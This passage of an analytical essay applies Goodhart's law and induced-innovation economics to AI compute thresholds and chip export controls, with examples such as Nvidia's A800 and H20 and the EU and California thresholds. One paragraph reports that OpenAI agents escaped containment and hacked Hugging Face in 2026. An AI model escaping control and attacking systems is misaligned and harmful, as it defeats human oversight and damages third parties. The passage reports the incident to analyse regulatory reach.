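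A forecaster also can't settle the matter by testing for a break in the relation between compute and capability. Rudebusch's test used 240 quarters of data and the exact dates of the rule changes, and it still missed most of the changes. The chip controls have existed for four years, buyers anticipated some of them by months, and only a few developers in China train models near the frontier. If a test on so little data finds no break, that is weak evidence that the relation will survive the next rule.

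## Goodhart's law and measures that come apart from capability

In 1975, a year before Lucas published his critique, the British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy. His conference paper *Problems of Monetary Management* dealt with the Bank of England's attempts to control the money supply, the total of cash and bank deposits. Goodhart, who advised the Bank, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The idea is now better known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to AI regulation because governments have based rules on a few numbers, such as a chip's speed and a model's training compute, that companies can partly control.

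### Britain's monetary targets

In data from the 1960s, the British money supply had a fairly steady relation to national income and interest rates. Economists at the Bank of England concluded that they could control money growth through interest rates alone, and in 1971 the Bank dropped its ceilings on bank lending. The relation then broke down, and the money supply grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, far more than that relation predicted. Part of this growth had nothing to do with spending. At times companies could borrow from one bank at a lower interest rate than another paid on large deposits, so they borrowed money just to deposit it, which added to the measured money supply.

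In December 1973 the Bank of England began to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate, a scheme bankers called the corset. Banks stayed within the limit partly by arranging loans that never appeared on their books. A company would issue a short-term IOU, its bank would guarantee the IOU, and an investor would buy it instead of putting the money in a deposit. The company got its loan and the investor got something almost as safe as a deposit, but the official money supply figure included neither. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books, and the money supply rose by about 5% in a single month.

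By then the government had made controlling money growth central to its campaign against inflation. It aimed for growth of 7% to 11% in 1980–81 and got about 19%. Inflation fell anyway, from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, and ministers gave up the target a few years later. Avoidance explains only some of the overshoot in money growth, since high interest rates also made bank deposits more attractive to ordinary savers. The corset is a clearer example because banks reduced the measured quantity while much of the underlying lending continued.

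### Four variants

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), listed four ways in which a proxy can fail once someone relies on it to make choices:

- **Regressional:** the cases with the highest scores owe part of their scores to luck or measurement error, so they are less good than they look.
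- **Extremal:** a relation that holds in the usual range fails at extreme values.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.
- **Adversarial:** people who are judged by the proxy change it without changing what it stands for.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law is the relevant one for AI rules. It requires a measurement that has consequences and someone who can change the measured quantity more easily than the thing it represents. It doesn't require scarcity, since a developer with unlimited chips would still have a reason to stay below a training threshold if complying with the duties above it were expensive enough.

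It also doesn't require anyone to change their plans for the future. In Lucas's account of the Phillips curve, the inflation figures remained accurate and the relation between inflation and unemployment shifted because people's expectations changed, whereas the corset changed what the figure itself measured.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The chip controls are the clearest AI example, because Nvidia redesigned its products around the published limits and said so. The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it reached both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 was 4% above the first limit and exactly at the second, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by reducing either the chip's processing performance or its link speed.

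Within weeks, Nvidia put the A800 on sale in China. It was an A100 whose links Nvidia had slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Nvidia told reporters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Year the controls reached it |
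|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | 2025 |

The figures are for the fastest server version of each chip, with memory bandwidth rounded. The A800 and H800 calculated just as fast as the chips they replaced, but their links to other chips were slower. Slower links matter when many chips train one model together, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Engineers later put a lot of work into getting more from the H800. But the rule's test did not cover chips with slow links, however fast they calculated.

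In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips that were each below the limit. A TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 also triggered the restriction. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2.

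The H20 falls just within the remaining limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. To meet these limits, Nvidia cut calculating speed by about 85% from the H100's. It kept the H100's full link speed, which the rules no longer limited, and raised the memory bandwidth, which they had never limited.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and it often limits how quickly a finished model can answer. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters in use, but it can use a single reading to serve several users at once. The time for one step is therefore roughly the longer of two times:

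$$t = \max\left(\frac{\text{size of the model}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{users} \times \text{operations per token}}{\text{calculating speed}}\right)$$

A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take the H20 17.5 milliseconds to read from memory and the H100 about 21. Running at top speed on 8-bit numbers, the H20 needs about half a millisecond to do the calculations for one user, and the H100 needs much less. For up to 37 users at once, reading takes longer than calculating on both chips, so the H20 is about 20% faster. With 300 users, calculation becomes the limit, and the H100 is nearly seven times faster. The KrASIA report's figure that the H20 has a fifth of the H100's capability for running finished models is therefore plausible for heavily loaded servers but too low for lightly loaded ones.

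The government eventually regulated the properties it had left out. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, and its January 2026 policy also set a ceiling on memory bandwidth. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary until January 2025, had warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and it could still do AI work, she would restrict it the next day. But BIS took about a year to restrict the A800, and the government took well over a year to restrict the H20.

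Nvidia broke no rule by doing this, and a limit that leads a company to make a weaker chip has partly worked. The H20 is much worse for training. The A800 is the better example of Goodhart's law, since it met the limit without losing any calculating speed. Nvidia wasn't short of anything in either case, but it could sell the chip only if one number was low enough.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese companies trained leading models, including Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. They argue that limits on hardware restrict the most visible infrastructure but do not reliably restrict what people can build with it. The failure of the 2022 test explains part of this, because the H800 complied with the test but was nearly equivalent to an H100. But better methods could also have produced strong models on weaker chips,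 so these examples alone don't show how much of the result came from the badly chosen measure.

Forecasters can no longer summarise a chip with one number. The H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as the H100. A forecaster who adds up the TPP of China's chips and converts the total into capability, using a ratio from the A100 and H100, will get a reasonable answer for training but will underestimate how many users those chips can serve. The ratio changed because Nvidia designed the H20 for a rule that counted TPP and ignored memory bandwidth.

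### Models above the training thresholds

Training thresholds also attach consequences to a number, which the developer usually calculates. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on estimating training compute for the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Developers may work from the hardware (how many chips ran, for how long and at what speed) or from the size of the model and its training data, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. California's count is cumulative, like the EU's. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that it includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) or other material modification.

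The Commission kept the $10^{25}$ threshold in those guidelines, though the AI Act allows it to change the number. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU, unlike American lawmakers, can also designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk. A European developer that stays under the threshold therefore can't be certain that it has avoided the duties.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. Another 22 probably fall below that threshold, but Epoch can't rule out that they exceed it, mainly because many developers publish too little to calculate a total. Of the 33, Epoch rates only nine as high-precision estimates and gives no figure for eight.

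When developers provide no details, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its test results. It takes models whose compute is known, fits an S-shaped curve between compute and scores on each benchmark, and reads off the compute that matches the other model's score. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method put it above the threshold at $1.5 \times 10^{25}$.

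Such estimates are useful for a rough count of large models, but they can't show whether the relationship between compute and capability has changed, because the method assumes that it hasn't. If a developer built an unusually capable model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, Epoch's method would overestimate the model's compute and might place it above the threshold. Epoch derived the listed figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o in this way.

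### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Developers can stay below a compute threshold, deliberately or not, without losing a corresponding amount of capability. A statement from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether they do so deliberately. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under $10^{26}$ operations, in many cases considerably less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also wrote that outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, so it should be close to what California counts.

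Anthropic's use of "considerably less" than $10^{26}$ is weak evidence that it kept its models small to avoid California's law, whose threshold is exactly $10^{26}$. A developer that wants to avoid a threshold and still have the best possible model will use almost as much compute as the threshold allows, since doing so brings no extra duties.

Anthropic would also have gained little by avoiding the threshold. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is under California's threshold but at five times the EU's, so it has to meet the heavier European duties anyway. The company publicly supported California's law before the governor signed it, and it already published safety reports on its models. The law's duties also cost little compared with training, since $10^{26}$ operations cost about \$140 million at \$2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed.

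Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods, which fits with efficiency roughly tripling each year. But better methods explain only how a frontier model can use so little compute, not why Anthropic stopped there, since it could have used the same methods in a larger run. Anthropic needs chips for experiments and for serving its users, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so it had commercial reasons to stop that were unrelated to the law.

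Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, also pointed out that the word "most" in the statement is consistent with higher totals for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable. If those models did exceed $10^{26}$, Anthropic is subject to California's law regardless of how much compute its other models used, which makes avoiding the law an even less likely motive.

Better methods are therefore the more likely explanation, together with ordinary decisions about cost. The disclosure is strong evidence that $10^{26}$ no longer separates frontier models from the rest, but only weak evidence of avoidance. It also affects forecasts. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in initial training, and now considers a figure four times lower. In the toy forecast, a forecaster who overestimates $F$ by a factor of four and then fits the formula to the model's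 actual score will underestimate $A$ by the same factor, which is worth 9 points. The forecaster would attribute progress from methods to compute, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone.

Kaplan was replying to a proposal that raises the same problem with a different measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss predicts well at present partly because no company gains anything by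 keeping it high. A company held to a loss limit would have a reason to put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, and its models could go on improving at the same measured loss.

### The bunching test

Economists commonly test whether people adjust a number to stay on the right side of a legal cut-off by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side. In 2010, for example, Emmanuel Saez found bunching in American tax returns near the income at which a tax credit for low earners first reaches its maximum. It appeared among self-employed people but not among wage earners, whose employers report their pay. This suggests that many of the self-employed had adjusted what they reported rather than how much they worked.

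The same test would work for training compute if there were enough models. In the invented example below, each row covers a range whose upper end is about 26% above its lower end. An analyst estimates the expected numbers by drawing a smooth curve through the rows further from the cut-off.

| Training compute ($10^{24}$ FLOP) | Expected models | Observed models |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–6.3 | 24 | 23 |
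| 6.3–7.9 | 22 | 22 |
| 7.9–10.0 | 20 | 30 |
| *EU threshold* | | |
| 10.0–12.6 | 18 | 8 |
| 12.6–15.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 15.8–20.0 | 14 | 15 |

There are ten more models than expected just below the threshold and ten fewer just above it, which suggests that about ten developers scaled back their plans to stay under. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only 20 of the 38 models in the two rows next to the threshold would be expected to fall below it, and the probability of 30 or more doing so is less than one in a thousand.

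The same pattern would mean very little with few models. If only five models fell in those two rows and four of them were below the threshold, the proportion would be about the same, but the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 22%. The real numbers are closer to five than to 38. Epoch's list has only six models with estimates between $1.0$ and $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and only two with estimates above $10^{26}$. Those two are xAI's Grok-3, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$, and Claude Opus 4, at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and the true figure could be on either side of $10^{26}$.

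Errors in the estimates weaken the test further. Suppose a developer stopped at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to stay below the EU's threshold. If an outsider's estimate could be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, it could fall anywhere from about $4 \times 10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{25}$, a range that covers about seven rows of a table like the one above. Ten extra models spread over seven rows would add one or two to each, while the count in a row that should contain 20 models will often be off by four or five by chance. The EU's guidelines allow even a developer's own figure to be off by 30%, which is more than the width of a row.

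No one appears to have found bunching at $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$. Given these problems, the lack of a finding is weak evidence about whether developers avoid the thresholds. The six models just above $10^{25}$ are also weak evidence, because the EU's duties began to apply only in August 2025, after all six had been trained or announced, though some developers knew the number from late 2023 and could have acted on it early, as Lucas's argument would predict. A list that includes only models above the threshold also can't show how many stopped just below it.

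To establish Goodhart's law, an analyst who finds bunching would also have to check whether models just below the cut-off are unusually capable for their reported compute. Suppose a developer had planned to use $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and cuts its run to $9 \times 10^{24}$ because of the threshold. In the toy forecast, the model's score drops from 101.2 to 99.3, as the formula predicts, so compute is as good a guide to capability as before. The proxy fails only if the reported figure falls and the score stays at 101.2. That gap of about 2 points is roughly the size of three months of efficiency gains and would be hard to detect in one model.

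Both checks need figures from hardware records, not benchmark scores, for models above and below the threshold. Regulators could collect this data, but outsiders mostly can't.

### A filter for closer scrutiny

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they are only a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, warned against relying on training compute alone, because training needs keep changing and compute doesn't measure how people use a model. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the report still accepted compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny".

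This is a good answer to the complaint that many models above the line are harmless. A harmless model above the line creates some paperwork for its developer and takes some of the regulator's time. Dangerous models below the line are a bigger problem, because nobody examines them more closely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives DeepSeek's models as an example. They would fall below California's threshold, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

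Gupta and Reddie go further and argue that the filter screens for the wrong thing. They are concerned about the use of AI as a weapon, and describe how the Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of parameters on small, cheap Nvidia computers. They also mention a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied warships. They argue that compute "steadily became the objective" because governments never defined the harm precisely.

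These military examples show a limitation of compute as a measure, but they are not cases of adversarial Goodhart. The Ukrainian models are small because a small model is good enough for the task and runs on modest hardware, and they would be just as small if no threshold existed. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that was a good guide until people had a reason to change it, and compute was never a good guide to this kind of danger. The distinction matters because a regulator can respond to gaming with audits or a broader count, but neither would help find a dangerous model that needs hardly any compute.

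The filter defence is weakest against deliberate avoidance, because the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay below the threshold. The EU can designate smaller models, which reduces the benefit of avoidance. California has no equivalent power over individual models, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that a state department must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating. These reports should help the thresholds keep up with gradual improvements in methods, but they would do less about a developer that adjusts to each new threshold, as Nvidia did with each new chip rule.

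A filter's usefulness also depends on the steps that follow it. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. That threshold concerns the incident itself, so a lower compute threshold would not necessarily have brought the hack within the law.

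The defence does not help forecasters much, because a forecast depends on the actual value of $F$, while a filter only has to put a model on the right side of a threshold. If an estimate of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is four times too high, the filter still correctly places the model above the EU's threshold, but the toy forecast is off by 9 points.

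## Induced innovation and techniques that save a scarce input

In the toy forecast, algorithmic efficiency triples every year whether or not a government restricts chips. Stockpiling chips or redesigning them to fit a legal limit would not change that rate, but a shortage might. Induced innovation is technical change whose direction responds to the scarcity or price of an input. Economists have argued since the 1930s about when scarcity leads people to invent ways of using less of the scarce input. The answer depends largely on how easily other inputs can replace it.

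### Hicks's claim and Salter's objection

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions will economise on the input that has become more expensive. Historians later used this idea to explain why some countries mechanised before others (Acemoglu, 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*). H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that technology advanced faster in nineteenth-century America than in Britain because American workers were scarce and expensive, which gave employers more reason to install machines. Robert Allen made a similar argument about Britain's Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny and the water frame spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and much more slowly in France and India, where the labour they saved was cheap.

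The slow spread in India is good evidence that wages affect which machines employers buy, but weaker evidence about invention, because the machines already existed by then.

The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter made a more basic objection in 1960. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, whichever input the savings come from. Even after wages rise, a method that saves \$1 million of fuel is worth as much as one that saves \$1 million of labour. Firms that seem to be inventing labour-saving methods may therefore only be switching to methods they already know.

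Charles Kennedy offered a partial answer in 1964. Suppose that researchers can make either labour or fuel 10% more productive, for about the same effort. If the firm spends \$8 million on labour and \$2 million on fuel, the labour project saves about \$800,000 and the fuel project about \$200,000. Salter is right that a dollar saved on labour is worth the same as a dollar saved on fuel, but an equal percentage improvement saves more dollars on a larger bill. An economist who wants to predict the direction of research therefore has to know whether scarcity raises or lowers the bill for the scarce input. It could do either, because the price rises but the firm buys less.

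### Two inputs, each with its own efficiency

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, built a model that settles which way the bill moves. Applied to an AI developer, it needs two inputs. Let $K$ be the compute that the developer can use in a year and $L$ its research labour. Each has an efficiency term, $A$ for compute (as in the toy forecast) and $B$ for labour. The developer's output is

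$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(A K)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(B L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The halves give the two inputs equal weight to keep the arithmetic simple. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other and is unrelated to the variance in Lucas's model. If compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour, the developer reduces its ratio of compute to labour by about 5% when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and by about 20% when $\sigma$ is 2.

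Researchers and chips are easier to substitute for each other if a few careful people can learn from small experiments whether an idea works than if that requires a large training run. Economists have only begun to estimate which is true of AI research.

Assume that the price of each input equals what one more unit would add to output. Under a ban, this is the value of an extra chip to the developer, whatever the official price. The ratio of the two bills is then

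$$\frac{\text{compute bill}}{\text{labour bill}} = \left(\frac{A K}{B L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

If $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a fall in $K$ increases compute's share of the total bill. The developer can't easily replace compute with labour, so compute's value per unit rises by a larger factor than its quantity falls. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and compute's share shrinks, because the developer switches to labour and compute's value per unit rises by a smaller factor than its quantity falls.

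Acemoglu describes the same result as a balance between two effects. The price effect encourages inventions for the scarce input, since each unit saved is worth more. The market size effect favours the abundant input, since there is more of it for an invention to improve. The price effect is stronger when $\sigma$ is below 1, and the market size effect is stronger when $\sigma$ is above 1. When $\sigma$ equals 1, the two effects cancel and scarcity doesn't change the direction of research.

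Suppose the developer starts with 100 units of each input and $A = B = 1$, so its output is 100. A chip ban then cuts its compute to 25 units.

| | Before the ban | After, hard to substitute ($\sigma = 0.5$) | After, easy to substitute ($\sigma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a unit of compute relative to labour | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Compute's share of the total bill | 50% | 80% | 33% |
| Output | 100 | 40 | 56 |
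| Rise in output if $A$ improves by 10% | 5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Rise in output if $B$ improves by 10% | 5% | 1.9% | 6.6% |

Before the ban, the developer has no reason to prefer improving compute efficiency over labour efficiency. After the ban, if compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other, a 10% improvement in compute efficiency raises output four times as much as a 10% improvement in labour efficiency, so the developer should move researchers to compute-saving methods. If they are easy to substitute, the labour improvement raises output twice as much as the compute improvement, and the developer should move researchers to building tools that make researchers more productive.

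When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the incentive also weakens as research succeeds. Once the developer has raised $A$ to 4, its 25 units of compute do the work of 100, and compute is back to half of the bill. Any speed-up in efficiency gains caused by scarcity should therefore fade unless the shortage keeps getting worse. When $\sigma$ is 2, each improvement in $B$ increases labour's share of the bill further, so research keeps moving away from compute.

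### Redirecting research and doing more of it

Scarcity can lead a developer to use less compute with known methods, to invent methods that use less, or to invent more overall. Running several small experiments before a large one, or copying a published technique, saves compute with known methods. Neither involves innovation, and developers with plenty of chips could do the same. In the formula, the ratio of $K$ to $L$ changes while the best available $A$ and $B$ stay the same.

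A chip shortage can increase the share of research aimed at saving compute while reducing the total amount of that research. Suppose a developer has 100 people working on better methods, 50 of them on compute efficiency. A shortage reduces its revenue, so it can keep only 60 people, of whom 40 work on compute efficiency. The share working on efficiency has risen from 50% to 67%, but the number has fallen from 50 to 40. If efficiency improves at a rate proportional to that number, $A$ grows more slowly than it did before the shortage.

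The worked example has the same feature. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, a 10% improvement in $A$ was worth 4.8 units of output before the ban. After the ban, it is worth 7.8% of a much smaller output, or 3.1 units. Compute efficiency is now the better of the two projects, but if research costs the same as before, the developer has less reason to pay for either.

In a 2010 paper on labour, Acemoglu later worked out when scarcity speeds up invention instead of only redirecting it. Scarce labour encourages technical advances if they reduce what one more worker would add to output, and discourages them if they increase it. Machines that do a worker's job are most useful where workers are few, while tools that make every worker more productive are most useful where there are many. Acemoglu points out that most standard growth models describe tools of the second kind and therefore predict that scarcity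 slows progress, the opposite of Habakkuk's claim.

For the two-input formula, the condition for a small cut in compute to increase the value of compute-saving research is

$$\frac{\text{compute bill}}{\text{labour bill}} < \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

The right-hand side is zero or negative when $\sigma$ is 1 or more, so scarcity never speeds up compute-saving research in that case. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the right-hand side equals 1, so scarcity speeds up this research only if the compute bill is smaller than the labour bill. The developer in the example started at that limit, and the ban pushed it well past.

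A different developer could meet the condition if compute were only 20% of its costs and $\sigma$ were 0.25. If its compute supply fell by a fifth, output would drop by 6%, compute's share of costs would rise to 33%, and the value of a 10% improvement in $A$ would rise from 1.7 units to 2.7. Scarcity is most likely to speed up invention when the scarce input is essential but a small part of total costs, because a shortage then makes the input much more valuable without shrinking the business much, so it can still pay for the research.

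More invention doesn't guarantee more output either. In one of Acemoglu's examples, the government sets a minimum wage 25% above the market wage. Employment falls by almost half, and employers respond by improving their technology from 0.75 to 0.80 on the model's scale. Total output minus the cost of the technology can be higher or lower than before. Similarly, a chip ban could make $A$ grow faster and still leave the developer with weaker models.

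### Energy, cotton and critical minerals

Most evidence on induced innovation comes from patents, because they are dated and sorted by subject. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used data from 1970 to 1994 to relate energy prices to American patents for technologies that save energy or replace fossil fuels. When energy prices rose by 10%, these technologies' share of all patents rose by about 3.5% in the long run. The response took a little under four years on average. Popp also found that the usefulness of existing knowledge, measured by how often later patents cited earlier ones, strongly affected patenting in these technologies.

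Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026), in *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, applied a similar method to 48 materials used in batteries, wind turbines and electronics. From 3.2 million groups of related patents filed in Europe between 1978 and 2020, they selected about 145,000 that mentioned one of the materials, then searched these for sentences that combined a material's name with words for reducing, replacing or recycling it. They checked the results by hand and kept 765 patents for methods that save a mineral. Higher prices over the previous three years increased the share of mineral-saving patents but had little effect on patents that relied on a mineral without saving it. The effect was strongest for battery minerals and rare earths.

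Both studies measure shares of patents, so they are evidence that high prices redirect invention, but they can't show whether total invention rose. The mineral-saving patents number fewer than 20 a year, spread over dozens of materials, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The American Civil War is a cleaner test because its cause had nothing to do with British technology. Before the war, about three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton came from the American South. When the war cut off most of this supply, British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to spin. W. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) used British patents to show that inventors then concentrated on machines suited to Indian cotton. As these machines came into use, the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level, even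 though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful.

Inventors in the cotton case made the abundant input more useful rather than learning to use less of the scarce one. Acemoglu's theory predicts this when inputs are easy to substitute. A Chinese AI developer that has lost access to the H100 but can still buy weaker chips is in a similar position to a Lancashire mill. The cotton case suggests that its engineers will put much of their effort into getting more from those weaker chips. Some of that work will reduce the number of operations that any developer needs, but some will help only on those particular chips.

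### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, lasers, catalysts and electronics. China supplied nearly all of them in 2010, when it tightened its export restrictions after a territorial dispute with Japan. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal. They stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and relaxed the restrictions.

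In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues studied how industries that use rare earths responded. They measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by combining how much of each metal it needs, directly and through its suppliers, with how hard that metal is to replace. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. To identify inventions that improved how industries used these metals, they searched patents worldwide for mentions of rare earths and used a language model to pick out the relevant ones.

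Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them rose sharply, and by more than patents in the same industries generally. Exports rose too. An industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had export growth 0.35 percentage points a year higher between 2010 and 2018, compared with 2002–2009, or nearly 3% over eight years. *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, a column by Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues on an earlier version of the work, reported a larger effect on productivity in Japan, of about 0.5 percentage points a year.

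Industries in China, which still had plenty of rare earths, did not have the same export growth, and the more exposed ones became less productive relative to others. This makes a worldwide boom in magnets and electronics a less likely explanation for the results. The timing also fits, since Toyota, Honda and several other carmakers announced plans to use less rare earth as early as 2010.

Alfaro and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour, and found it well below 1 in many industries. They had no international data on what firms spent on rare earths, so they inferred the elasticity from how strongly patents responded to prices. This method assumes the theory's claim that hard-to-replace inputs attract more invention, so the low estimate isn't independent support for the theory and is useful only to economists who already accept it.

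The evidence for redirected research is strong here, but rare earths are an unusually favourable case. They often make up a tiny part of the product they go into, and scarcity of such an input can increase invention instead of only redirecting it. A carmaker could absorb a large rise in the price of magnets and still fund research. Compute is one of a frontier AI developer's largest costs, so an equally severe shortage would do far more damage. The restrictions also raised prices for every manufacturer outside China, while chip controls put some developers at a disadvantage to rivals who have plenty of chips.

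### The 2007 rule on exports to China

A rule that BIS issued on 19 June 2007 is a closer precedent for the chip controls. It required a licence to export certain products to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. The products also had civilian uses, and many American exporters stopped selling them to avoid legal risk.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies on a change that BIS made while writing the rule. A July 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods, but after comments from industry, BIS removed 18 and controlled the other 59. The study uses data from 2001 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only from the 18. Both groups had the same warning from the draft, so early reactions to it are unlikely to explain a difference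 between them.

The controls cut firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% compared with the earlier average. Firms found some replacements elsewhere, but their imports of these goods from all countries still fell by 55.4%. Their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. These increases began soon after the controls and grew over time.

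This is the best evidence that a shortage can increase total invention. Patents on the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms had not simply moved inventors between subjects. R&D spending and the number of active inventors rose too, which makes it less likely that the firms were only filing more patents for the same work.

BIS chose the 18 categories mainly for their military usefulness, so the goods it left on the list were on average more important to China's armed forces. If the Chinese government also increased its support for militarily useful technology after 2007, the importers of those goods would have invented more even without the rule. Liu and colleagues allow for differences between counties in each year, but that wouldn't remove the effect of national support for particular industries. They found that the response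 came mainly from firms the state did not own, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although private firms can receive subsidies too.

The other reason is that a patent related to a controlled product may describe a way to make it in China rather than a way to use less of it. Patents from domestic suppliers are much more likely to describe ways to make it. Chinese companies that had sold controlled products to the affected firms more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies, with no significant change in their other patents. In the AI case, the equivalent would be a burst of invention at Chinese chipmakers, which would increase $K$, the compute that Chinese developers can get, without changing $A$. A forecaster who counted the resulting progress as faster growth in algorithmic efficiency would be attributing hardware progress to software.

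### Sanctions on named companies

Studies of a different American sanction, the Entity List, have found the opposite effect or none. The list contains foreign organisations that the Commerce Department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to sell a listed company almost anything that comes from the United States. The number of Chinese firms on the list rose from 3 in 2010 to 345 in 2022.

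*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) matched firms that the US government put on sanctions lists between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Before the sanctions, the two groups' patent applications followed similar trends. Afterwards, the sanctioned firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the others. The fall was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them.

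Almost all of the decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before. Among firms without American partners, total and high-tech patents rose somewhat, mainly because more of them filed at least one patent in a given year. Firms with a large stock of good patents had smaller declines. These results suggest that the sanctions affected innovation by cutting firms off from knowledge as well as goods.

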